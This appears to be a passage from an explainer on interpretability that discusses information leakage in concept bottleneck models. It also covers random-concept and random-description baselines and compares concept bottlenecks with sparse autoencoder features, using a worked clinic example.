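Developers can train the network and the rule together to make the final decisions more accurate. The network may then learn to put extra information into its scores, which is called leakage.

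Suppose that half of all patients have a cough, and half of the patients in each group are also breathless. The right decision is to refer those who have both symptoms, but "breathless" isn't on the list of concepts. The network might learn these scores:

| Cough? | Breathless? | Cough score | Should the clinic refer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.9 | Yes |
| Yes | No | 0.7 | No |
| No | Yes | 0.3 | No |
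| No | No | 0.1 | No |

If we count a score above 0.5 as a yes, the network identifies every cough correctly. The rule "refer if the cough score is above 0.8" also makes every decision correctly. The clinic turns away every patient with a cough who isn't breathless, but the rule doesn't include breathlessness, so a reader would naturally take it to mean that the clinic refers people who clearly have a cough.

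### Measuring leakage

*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) gives a formula for how much a concept's score leaks about the decision:

concept-task leakage = (I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)) / H(y)

Here c is the true concept, ĉ is the network's score and y is the right decision. I measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and H(y) is the total uncertainty about the decision. Negative results count as 0. In the cough example, H(y) is 0.81 bits. Knowing whether a patient has a cough provides 0.31 bits about the decision, while the score provides all 0.81. The leakage is therefore 0.5/0.81, or about 0.62. A similar formula measures how much more two scores reveal about each other than the true concepts do. *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) credits both measures to Parisini and colleagues.

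*Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports both measures for four designs, with one training run for each:

| Design | Leakage about the decision | Leakage between concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding model, which uses a list of numbers for each concept | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic concept bottleneck | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based concept bottleneck | 0.002 | 0.000 |

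The values are much lower than in the cough example, but they are averages. If one concept out of 100 leaked as badly as the cough score, it would raise the average by only 0.006. A low value also doesn't guarantee a readable decision. The energy-based design scores almost zero because it predicts the answer from the image instead of the concepts, so people can't rely on the concepts to explain the answer.

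Missing concepts make leakage worse. Adding "breathless" to the clinic's list would let a simple rule make every decision correctly from two scores without leakage. When developers don't know which concepts are missing, they can limit the extra information the scores carry. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds a penalty on this information during training, which substantially reduced leakage even when the researchers removed many of the concepts. It also reports higher accuracy than a network without a bottleneck.

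Another remedy, which *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) attributes to Havasi and colleagues, is to round every score to yes or no before applying the rule. In the cough example, 0.9 and 0.7 both become yes, which removes the hidden information. But no rule based on the rounded score can be right about more than 75% of patients.

Some developers preserve accuracy by letting the final rule use unnamed information from the original input alongside the concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that forbidding such bypasses can make a model substantially worse at its task. This is a good reason to use a bypass if the main aim is accuracy, but a person who reads only the weights on the concepts will miss part of the rule.

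### Random words and random concepts

If a model's decisions depend on the names of its features, replacing those names with irrelevant ones should reduce its accuracy. Researchers have tried this with models that compare images and text. To recognise a hen, one method prompts a language model for descriptions of hens, scores how well the image matches each description, and averages the scores. The average is a linear rule with equal weights, and its inputs appear to be facts about hens.

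*Waffling around for Performance* (2023) randomly picked a few descriptions from those written for all the classes and gave the same ones to every class. Average accuracy across several datasets was 58.16%, compared with 58.56% when each class had its own descriptions. The paper concludes that much of the benefit comes from averaging over varied wordings. The text in this test also included the class name, which probably accounts for most of the accuracy.

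*Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?* (2024) tested descriptions with the class names removed. The descriptions a language model wrote for each class performed about as well as descriptions assigned to classes at random, and worse on two datasets, so a sensible-sounding list may not be the reason a classifier works. Descriptions can still carry useful information, since the paper's own method of choosing them for each class consistently did best.

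The formula for changing coordinates explains how random concepts can work. Suppose an image's embedding has 512 numbers, and a bottleneck scores it against 512 random directions. The scores are the embedding multiplied by a matrix that is almost certainly invertible, so any linear rule over the embedding has an exact equivalent over the scores. Labeling the directions "has feathers", "is made of metal" and so on would not change the rule's accuracy.

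*Concept Flow Models* (2026) proves a version of this result in which the number of random concepts needed grows in proportion to the length of the embedding. The paper proposes splitting the decision into a tree of smaller ones, each with its own short list of concepts. Every branch would then need enough random concepts, so good accuracy with short lists is better evidence that the concepts matter.

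### Asking a language model

Developers can also get named inputs by asking a language model yes-or-no questions, as in the logistic regression over ten plain-language inputs described earlier. A yes-or-no answer can't hide information in the difference between 0.7 and 0.9, but its mistakes can still leak information. Suppose a language model reads the clinic's notes and answers "Does this patient have a cough?" with yes only if the patient has a cough and is also breathless. It is right about 75% of patients, and the rule "refer if yes" makes every decision correctly, but only because the answers also depend on breathlessness, which neither the question nor the rule mentions.

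A nurse could discover this by answering the same question from the same notes, since the nurse's answers would differ from the original answers for a quarter of the patients. A score of 0.7 is much harder to check, because nobody knows what a cough scored 0.7 should look like.

### Comparing the two approaches

Neither approach necessarily loses much accuracy. Rules over autoencoder features usually do somewhat worse than rules over raw activations. Concept bottlenecks can match ordinary networks, but some of that accuracy may come from leakage or a bypass. A fair comparison would include both a bottleneck's accuracy and how much its scores leak.

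People name a feature after training by guessing what it represents, and the guess may be false, too broad or based on only the strongest examples. With a concept, they start from a definition and can compare the network's scores with human labels. Even if the rounded scores matched the labels perfectly, there could still be leakage, as the cough score shows.

Length is a problem for both. People in the apartment experiments had trouble predicting what a rule with eight inputs would output. Kantamneni and colleagues used 16 inputs in their more readable rules and 128 in their more accurate ones. Most features are zero for any one text, so a reader has fewer to consider when trying to understand a single decision. A bottleneck's designers can choose a short list of concepts, but leaving out relevant ones encourages leakage.

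Supporters of sparse autoencoders also argue that comparing them with probes is the wrong test. Someone has to name a property in advance to use a probe or a concept bottleneck, while an autoencoder can suggest properties that nobody thought to look for. Lamsiyah and colleagues accept that a reusable vocabulary of features can help with this kind of exploration, even if it doesn't improve predictions.

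In the neutrino study, Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues found brightness and quality features that the direction estimate hardly used, so they trained a second output to predict the error in direction. When they used this output to select the most reliable 20% of events, the median error was 3.2 degrees, compared with 20.2 degrees when they selected events by the best single detector measurement. The second output received the original activations rather than the named features, so the names helped the researchers decide what to build but didn't make the resulting rule easier to read.
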